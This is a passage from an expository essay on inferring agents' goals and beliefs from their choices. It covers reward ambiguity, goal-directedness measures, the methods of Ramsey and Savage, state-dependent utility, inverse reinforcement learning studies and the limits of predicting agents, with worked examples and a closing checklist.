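The operator's machine has four expected rewards, one for each action in each state. To make only one policy optimal, we can choose any two values for Ψ and any two positive losses for the wrong actions. The policy therefore restricts the four rewards only by two inequalities. If all four policies are optimal, both losses must be zero and the reward function is trivial.

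The full set of optimal policies therefore distinguishes indifference from strict preference, but an observer would need to see the whole set. An indifferent operator who always opens the machine behaves exactly like one who strictly prefers to open it. A single policy is enough if it takes every optimal action with positive probability, but few agents break ties this way.

Even the full set can't distinguish a reward for a working machine from a reward for the act of leaving a working machine alone and opening a broken one, because both have the same single optimal policy. A change in the environment can reveal which reward the operator has. Suppose the operator learns that opening a working machine is now more likely to keep it working than leaving it alone. An operator who wants the machine to work should then open it at every step, while one who values the old routine should still leave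 a working machine alone. Skalse and colleagues likewise expect data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity.

But data from one environment may be a poor guide to the next. Suppose opening a broken machine repairs it with probability 0.6. A reward of 1 for a successful repair has an expected value of 0.6, and so does a reward of 1.5 for a failed one, so observing the operator's policy in this environment cannot distinguish them. If repairs begin to succeed with probability 0.9, the expected rewards become 0.9 and 0.15. The same paper proves that if rewards may depend on the next state, then wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward function that fits the old environment perfectly may have any expected values in the new one.

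#### Preferring simpler explanations

Another test of a utility function is whether it makes the policy shorter to describe. For example, in an environment with 100 states, four actions and known transition probabilities, a policy might be uniquely optimal for an agent rewarded for being in one particular state.

| explanation | bits to specify the utility function | further bits to specify the policy |
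|---|---|---|
| constant utility | about 0 | 200 |
| reward for following the policy | 200 | 0 |
| reward for being in one particular state | about 7 | 0 |

Of the two universal constructions, constant utility is the simplest function but doesn't predict what the agent will do, and a reward for following the policy only restates the policy. By contrast, naming one of 100 states as the rewarded state takes log₂ 100, or about 7 bits, and the other 193 bits of the policy follow from the goal and the environment.

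The comparison is less helpful when the policy is already simple. For example, the policy "always press the first switch" is at least as short as most goals that would explain it. The lengths also depend on the language used to describe utility functions, so a peculiar goal looks simple in a language that has a short name for it.

#### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that gives an empty explanation a low score automatically. They ask how much better we can predict an agent's actions by supposing that it pursues a utility function than by treating all actions as equally likely. They don't assume that the agent succeeds. For a single decision, the prediction gives each action a probability in proportion to

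exp(β × expected utility of the action),

where β stands for the agent's competence, and they choose whichever β predicts best. The score is the average logarithm of the predicted probability of the agent's actual choice, minus the same average for uniform guessing. They call it *maximum entropy goal-directedness*.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves left or right. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, and the score is 0.19 in natural logarithms, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because β adjusts to their scale. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because a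 negative β makes the prediction perfect. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such behaviour a negative score instead.

Under a constant utility function, the formula gives all actions the same probability for every β, which is no better than guessing, so every agent scores 0. If the two situations are equally likely, the agent that always presses the first switch also scores 0 for every utility function on X and Y, because a preference for X that predicts its choice in one situation mispredicts it in the other. If situation 1 instead occurs 70 per cent of the time, the agent gets X 70 per cent of the time and scores 0.12 bits for a preference for X, even though it makes no effort to get X in situation 2.

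The measure allows utility to depend on the action itself, such as which switch the agent presses. In that case, an agent that always presses the first switch scores the full 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues extend the measure to agents with unknown goals by searching a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behavior. If the class includes a reward for following each policy, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. Whoever applies the measure must therefore exclude such functions before the search.

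Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like this that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their cases, the mouse's maze contains no cheese. All routes are then equally good for finding cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for it. They acknowledge that the mouse scores 0, but point out that 0 is also the highest score any mouse could get there. A score of 0 can therefore mean that the agent doesn't care about the goal or that it can't affect the outcome, as the equipment owner can't affect a daughter's exam result.

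Rajcic and Søgaard's other main objection is that a goal can be described in more or less detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and a tennis player may want to win or to win by a certain margin. Experiments could settle some of these questions, for example by replacing the cheese with another food. But they are right that the score depends on what we have already chosen to count as an outcome. If the situations are equally likely, the agent at the two switches scores 0 when we describe its outcomes as drinks and 1 bit when we describe them as switches pressed.

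## Inferring beliefs from choices that are assumed optimal

An agent that always presses the first of two switches may be indifferent between their outcomes, or it may want tea and wrongly believe the first switch always produces it. An observer who knows what the agent wants may be able to infer what it believes.

Suppose a walker loses 1 unit of utility by carrying an umbrella and 4 by getting soaked. She should take the umbrella if the probability of rain is at least 1/4. If she takes it, an observer might draw either of two conclusions:

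- If her choice is optimal in the real environment, the actual chance of rain is at least 1/4.
- If she maximises expected utility by her own lights, she believes the chance of rain is at least 1/4.

Neither conclusion, about the environment or about the agent's beliefs, implies the other. A tourist who wrongly thinks it rains most days in Cairo may carry an umbrella there, which is evidence about the tourist's beliefs but not about Cairo's weather. The actions of a machine that follows a card written by a good meteorologist are evidence about the weather, but the machine may have no beliefs. A walker who thinks the chance of rain is 0.9 when it is 0.3 makes the optimal choice despite a badly mistaken belief. The theorem that an optimal policy provides n log₂ m bits is about the environment, not the agent's beliefs.

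Both conclusions depend on the walker's utility function. If getting soaked is c times as bad as carrying an umbrella, her choice to carry one shows only that the probability of rain is at least 1/c. An observer who doesn't know c can't rule out any probability above zero. If her utility function is constant, the choice is consistent with every belief and every actual chance of rain.

### Trading belief against utility

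Suppose an agent has belief p and payoff table v. Take any other belief q that gives positive probability to the same situations, and replace each payoff v(s, a) by v(s, a) p(s)/q(s). The expected utility of every action stays the same, because

Σ q(s) [v(s, a) p(s)/q(s)] = Σ p(s) v(s, a), summed over all situations s.

Suppose the walker assigns rain a probability of 0.3. We can lower this to 0.1 without changing the walker's choices if we triple both rainy-day payoffs and multiply both dry-day payoffs by 0.7/0.9 = 7/9.

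| | rain | dry | expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| take umbrella, rain has probability 0.3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| leave umbrella, rain has probability 0.3 | −4 | 0 | −1.2 |
| take umbrella, rain has probability 0.1 | −3 | −7/9 | −1 |
| leave umbrella, rain has probability 0.1 | −12 | 0 | −1.2 |

Adding the same number to both rainy-day payoffs changes no choice, so we can remove a feature of the new payoffs that may look contrived, which is that carrying an umbrella is worse in the rain than in dry weather. If we add 20/9, the payoff is −7/9 for carrying the umbrella in any weather and about −9.8 for getting soaked. The walker is then an ordinary person who thinks rain is unlikely and hates getting wet.

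Letting the walker hear a forecast first doesn't distinguish the two versions of her. After the forecast, her belief in each kind of weather is proportional to her prior belief in it times the probability of the forecast in that weather. The factors p(s)/q(s) cancel as before, so both versions respond to every forecast in the same way.

The two beliefs must agree about which situations are possible. If q gave rain a probability of zero, no rainy-day payoff could affect her choice. For the same reason, an observer can't distinguish someone who is certain it won't rain from someone who doesn't care what happens if it does.

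### Recovering probabilities from bets

With only two actions, the observer has too little data to separate the walker's belief from her utilities. In *Truth and Probability* (1926), the philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to measure both from a richer set of choices. He didn't want to rely on bets for money, because an extra pound is worth less to a rich person and some people like or dislike betting itself.

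Suppose someone prefers tea to water. Ramsey's method works roughly as follows:

1. Find a proposition that she doesn't care about for its own sake, such as whether a particular coin will land heads. If she is indifferent between "tea if heads, water if tails" and "water if heads, tea if tails", she believes in heads to degree 1/2.
2. Use the coin to measure utilities. If she is indifferent between juice for certain and a coin toss between tea and water, the utility of juice is halfway between the other two. Repeating this with other drinks gives a scale as fine as necessary.
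3. Offer her tea if it rains and water if it doesn't, and find a drink z that she likes exactly as much as this gamble. Her degree of belief in rain is

p = [u(z) − u(water)] / [u(tea) − u(water)].

If the utilities of water, z and tea are 0, 0.3 and 1, her degree of belief in rain is 0.3. If she is indifferent among all the drinks, the formula gives 0/0. The method also fails at its first step, because she would be indifferent between the two coin gambles whatever she believed about the coin.

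Savage compares events directly. If an agent prefers a prize to nothing, and would rather receive it if it rains than if a certain coin sequence occurs, the agent considers rain more likely than that sequence. To get a number, we can use five tosses of a coin the agent considers fair, which have 32 equally likely sequences. If the agent prefers a bet on rain to a bet that pays on nine of the sequences, but prefers a bet that pays on ten of them to the bet on rain, the agent's probability of rain is between 9/32 and 10/32, or about 0.28 and 0.31. More tosses narrow the range. Savage's axioms ensure that these comparisons are consistent and can be made as fine as we like, and he proved that exactly one probability function then fits them.

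That uniqueness depends on his axiom P5, which requires the agent to prefer at least one action to another. An agent that is indifferent between all actions satisfies his other axioms, because each either holds trivially or applies only where there is a strict preference. Such an agent maximises expected utility under every probability function, so its choices are no evidence for any of them.

A very slight preference for the prize over nothing is enough to satisfy P5, but an agent with so slight a preference has little reason to compare the bets carefully. An experimenter who wants to measure a belief therefore needs a prize that the agent cares about.

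### When a prize is worth more in some situations

Savage's probabilities are unique only if the prize has the same utility in every situation. Robert Aumann pointed this out in a 1971 letter to Savage, using the example of a man whose beloved wife is about to have a dangerous operation. The man can choose a bet that pays $100 if she survives or one that pays $100 if a coin lands heads. He may prefer the bet on her survival even if he thinks she has an even chance of surviving, because money would mean little to him without her.

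Suppose he believes she has a 1/2 chance of surviving, and $100 adds 1 to his utility if she lives and 0.5 if she dies. The bet on her survival then adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to his expected utility. A bet on an unrelated event with probability t adds t × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75t. He is indifferent between the bets when t is 2/3, so Savage's method gives 2/3 as his probability that she survives. This is too high because the method treats the greater value of money if she lives as greater confidence that she will live. His choices still satisfy the axioms, since he prefers more money to less in both situations.

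Savage replied that the difficulty was serious but that he would live with it until something better came along. He suggested describing outcomes so completely that their value no longer depends on the situation. This requires the husband to consider outcomes such as his wife dying in the operation but being restored to him in good health. The husband can perhaps imagine this, but nobody can offer him a real bet on it.

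Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that the beliefs inferred from an agent's choices can depend on which currency is assumed to have constant value. Suppose a dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen, depending on which of three situations occurs, and an agent is indifferent between winning one dollar in any of the three. If dollars are equally valuable to the agent in every situation, its probabilities are 1/3 each. If yen are equally valuable in every situation, a dollar is worth most in the third, so the probabilities must be about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27 for the agent to be indifferent. Each assumption, combined with its probabilities, fits all the agent's bets in either currency.

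An observer can still recover how strongly evidence changes a belief. Suppose a medical report is three times as likely if the wife will survive as if she will die. The husband's odds on her survival rise from 1:1 to 3:1, and the odds that Savage's method assigns him rise from 2:1 to 6:1. Both triple, so the observer can work out how much weight he gives the report without knowing his original odds. This assumes that the report doesn't change how much he would value the money in each case.

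Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed in 1983 that the observer also ask about hypothetical choices with stated probabilities. The husband could imagine that his wife's chance of survival is 1/2 and then compare the same bets. If he again treats the bet on her survival like a bet with a 2/3 chance of winning, the observer can conclude that he already believed her chance was 1/2. However, this method relies on what people say they would choose in imaginary cases as well as on what they do.

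Jacques Drèze, and later Karni, also considered actions that change how likely the situations are. Such actions limit the trade-off between belief and utility, because probabilities must add up to 1 after every action. Suppose the husband can hire a better surgeon, who in his view would raise the chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.8. We got the false estimate of 2/3 by multiplying the original probability of survival by 4/3 and that of death by 2/3. The same factors turn 0.8 and 0.2 into 1.07 and 0.13, which add up to 1.2. The husband's choices between surgeons and bets therefore rule out the false estimate, provided that the surgeon affects only the chance of survival and not how much the husband values money in either case.

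### Mistaken beliefs and mistakes in planning

All these methods assume that the agent maximises expected utility given its beliefs, but people forget things and plan badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner's faults can include false beliefs.

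A chess player who loses quickly may be a poor player who wants to win or an excellent one who wants to lose. In general, if a planner and a reward function produce a policy, the opposite reward function produces the same policy when paired with a planner that reverses any reward function it is given and then acts as the original planner would. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the environment and what the person would do in every state, so further observation can't help. Every reward function is compatible with the policy, because some planner ignores the reward function and always returns that policy.

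A scientist might respond by preferring the simplest explanation. We can test this by measuring the complexity of a planner and reward function as the length of the shortest program that produces them. Two empty explanations are very simple by this measure. One pairs a constant reward function with a planner that always returns the observed policy, and the other pairs a reward for following the policy with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Given a program for any explanation that fits the policy, we can add a few instructions that apply its planner to its reward function, obtain the policy and build one of these empty explanations from it. The empty explanations are therefore at most those few instructions longer than the shortest alternative. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also adds very little to a program's length.

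They then conjecture that any explanation people would accept as reasonable is much more complex than these, because it would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, within and between cultures, about which behaviour is irrational. They conjecture that the policy doesn't contain all this information about what counts as a mistake, so a reasonable explanation must add it.

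The opposing view is that the reasonable explanation may be the shortest description of the policy. A person's goals and habits of thought produced the policy, so a short program for it might well have to reconstruct them. The empty explanations contain the policy, so their shortest programs would then contain the reasonable explanation too. Similarly, the shortest description of everything that happens in the physical world may consist of physical laws and starting conditions, even though the laws also determine what would have happened from different starting conditions. A counterargument is that nobody has found a simple way to infer a person's biases from their behaviour.

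The reply weakens the conjecture, but simplicity would still be a fragile guide. Even if the reasonable explanation is the shortest, the empty ones are only a few instructions longer. That difference could matter a great deal, since a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit makes an explanation 20 bits longer about a million times less likely. But differences of this size depend on the programming language, and nobody has shown that a natural choice of programming language would rank the explanations correctly. For the chess player, the description "wants to win and plays badly" would have to be slightly shorter than "wants to lose and plays well".

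Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as nearly rational behaviour. For example, we might assume that people who enter chess tournaments usually want to win. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must already share assumptions like this, since they often agree about each other's motives and mistakes.

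### Measuring people's beliefs about a game

If the observer assumes that the goal is known and the planning is nearly optimal, only the belief remains to be found. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, made these assumptions to infer what people believe about the effects of their actions. In their model, a person chooses each action with a probability proportional to

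exp(Q(s, a)),

where Q is roughly the value that the person expects from the action. Q depends on the known reward and on the transition probabilities the person believes in, so one can search for the beliefs that make the observed actions most likely.

Suppose an operator opens a broken machine 90 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves it alone, and the choice has no later consequences. Opening it is nine times as likely as leaving it alone, so the value of opening it must be higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. If a working machine is worth 4, the operator believes that opening it raises the chance of its working by 2.2/4 = 0.55. If a working machine is worth 8, the inferred increase is only 0.27. If the reward is constant, the model predicts that the operator will choose each action half the time, whatever the operator believes.

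A single task may not be enough to identify a person's beliefs. If the person always heads for the same target, the method may infer that they think every action leads straight to it. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks in which the rewards differ but the person's beliefs stay the same. In an experiment with 49 targets, they simulated a user who thought that the arrow keys set an object's velocity, when the keys changed its acceleration. The method recovered this user's belief that there was no inertia.

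They then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags at one of nine possible sites. After 9 to 18 practice rounds, each person played 45 rounds without help and 45 with help, in an order that varied between people. The researchers compared possible versions of the game's physics to find the one under which the unassisted play would have been closest to optimal. The best match was a slower game with weaker forces, so people played as if they underestimated gravity.

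The computer used this result to work out where each of the player's actions would have taken the spacecraft in the slower game, then chose the action that would bring the real spacecraft closest to that position. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

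This is good evidence that the inferred physics helped the computer predict what players were trying to do, but weaker evidence that players believed in that physics. The help reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might benefit anyone with slow reactions, even someone who understood the game perfectly. The experiment compared the help only with no help, not with another way of slowing the spacecraft. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too demanding.

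The inference also depends on knowing the reward. In the game, we can reasonably assume that people want to land safely. Reddy and colleagues report that their method can in principle work when the reward is unknown, but that learning the correct beliefs then usually becomes too difficult.

Much of the related research since then has tried to infer goals and treated mistaken beliefs as a source of error. Skalse and Abate (2024) describe several such studies in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn from data how people turn goals into actions, but ran into significant practical difficulties. Chan and colleagues (2021) found that a wrong account of how people choose can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the account improves. Viano and colleagues (2021) studied the effects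 of wrong assumptions about the dynamics and proposed a method intended to be more robust to such errors. Skalse and Abate think that no realistic account of human choice will ever be free of such errors, so they study how much error each standard account can tolerate.

### Predicting choices after the environment changes

An observer may know an agent's goal and all its beliefs about one environment and still not know what it would do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study a *grounded* agent, meaning one that correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions in its training environment. The observer sees the effects of every decision there, including the resulting utility, and assumes that the agent maximises expected utility in any new environment.

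In their example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Forty per cent of patients have blood pressure at a particular level, and for them treatment A always works and treatment B works half the time. Suppose the system must treat people who also take a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at that level. The training data don't show how either treatment would affect the other 60 per cent of patients once the drug has changed their blood pressure.

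Treatment A's overall success rate would be 40 per cent if it failed for all of them and 100 per cent if it worked for all of them. Treatment B's could be anything from 20 to 80 per cent. The system may therefore believe that A is better by as much as 0.8 or that B is better by as much as 0.4. Both beliefs fit everything it did and saw in training, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

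The observer could rule out B if more patients already had the relevant blood pressure. Suppose a share h of patients have it, with the same success rates among them. A's overall success rate is then at least h and B's is at most h/2 + (1 − h), so A is certain to be better if h is above 2/3.

Bellot and colleagues also calculate what happens under weaker assumptions about the system. The table shows how large an advantage the system might expect from treatment A. A negative number means it expects B to do better.

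| what the observer can assume | expected advantage of A |
|---|---|
| correct predictions in training and a known utility function | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| predictions that may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| a different measure of success, which counts at least 90 per cent of recorded successes | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| a measure of success with no known relation to the recorded one | −1 to 1 |

Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so the last row allows every possible preference. An observer who doesn't know how the agent's utility relates to the recorded utility can infer nothing about its choice in the new environment.

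Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer also cannot rule out any decision, whatever the training data, if the agent knows that something about certain variables has changed but not how. Telling both the agent and the observer more about the change can help, as can data from several environments, especially ones where someone has already fixed some of the relevant variables. This fits with Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem, in which an agent's choices reveal its causal beliefs because the observer sees it respond to a great many changes.

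Some beliefs can't be inferred from behaviour even in the training environment. One example is whether the medical system thinks a particular patient would have done equally well in a different social group. On a scale from 0 to 1, the range of answers compatible with the system's behaviour always has a width of 1 and always includes "equally well". From behaviour alone, we therefore can't infer that the system considers its decision unfair, or that it considers it even nearly fair.

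### Beliefs that fit any successful regulator

Virgo and colleagues attribute beliefs to an agent without using expected utility. They start with a set of good joint states of the agent and its environment. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting state, the combined system stays in that set forever. To attribute beliefs to the agent, an observer chooses a subset of the good states that the system never leaves once it has entered. In each of its internal states, the agent then "believes" that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in the subset.

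Suppose a thermostat turns its heater on at 19° or below, turns it off at 21° or above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. At each step, the heater raises the temperature by 1° if it is on, and the temperature falls by 1° if it is off. Starting at 19° with the heater on, the system runs through a cycle:

| heater | temperature |
|---|---|
| on | 19° |
| on | 20° |
| off | 21° |
| off | 20° |

The observer can say that the thermostat believes the temperature is 19° or 20° when the heater is on, and 20° or 21° when it is off. These beliefs also change sensibly. If the temperature is 19° or 20° and the heater is on, the next temperature will be 20° or 21°. A reading of 21° rules out 20°, and the thermostat then turns the heater off, so its attributed belief becomes 20° or 21°. This belief is less precise than the reading, but Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget information.

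They prove that this works for every good regulator. But another observer could include the condition in which the heater is on at 18°, since it leads back into the cycle. The thermostat would then "believe" that the temperature is 18°, 19° or 20° when the heater is on.

A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" about the door is trivial and never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose internal state changes as each new clue helps rule out suspects. If every condition counts as good, as with a constant utility function, then every agent is a good regulator. An observer can then attribute to any agent the belief that anything might be the case.

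This method requires the observer to know much more than the agent's choices. To find a suitable group of conditions, the observer has to know how both the agent and the environment work. Because the observer derives the beliefs from the real environment, they are guaranteed to be true as long as the system starts within that group. The observer therefore can't use the theorem to detect a mistaken belief like the Cairo tourist's. That requires an independent reason to think the agent is pursuing a particular goal under a different model of the world.

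### A checklist for reading beliefs from choices

Before inferring a belief from a choice, an observer should be able to answer the following questions.

1. **What does the agent want?** The observer needs the relative sizes of the payoff differences between actions. At least one difference must depend on the belief in question, so a constant utility function or a dominant action reveals nothing.
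2. **Does the value of an outcome depend on the situation?** If it might, the observer needs another source of evidence, such as actions that change the probabilities of the situations.
3. **Does the agent value the action itself?** Someone who enjoys carrying an umbrella may take one without expecting rain.
4. **How well does the agent plan?** The observer needs some account of the agent's errors that doesn't come from the same choices.
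5. **What did the agent observe, and what options did it think it had?** A person who leaves without an umbrella may not have known there was one in the cupboard.
6. **How precisely do the choices test the belief?** Taking an umbrella shows only that the probability of rain is above some threshold. Finding the probability itself takes bets at many different odds.
7. **Is the conclusion about the agent or about the world?** To infer the actual chance of rain, the observer also needs a reason to think that the agent's belief is accurate or that its choice is optimal in fact.
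8. **Will the conclusion be used in a new environment?** If so, the observer needs to know what has changed, what the agent knows about the change, and whether its earlier choices tested the beliefs that now matter.
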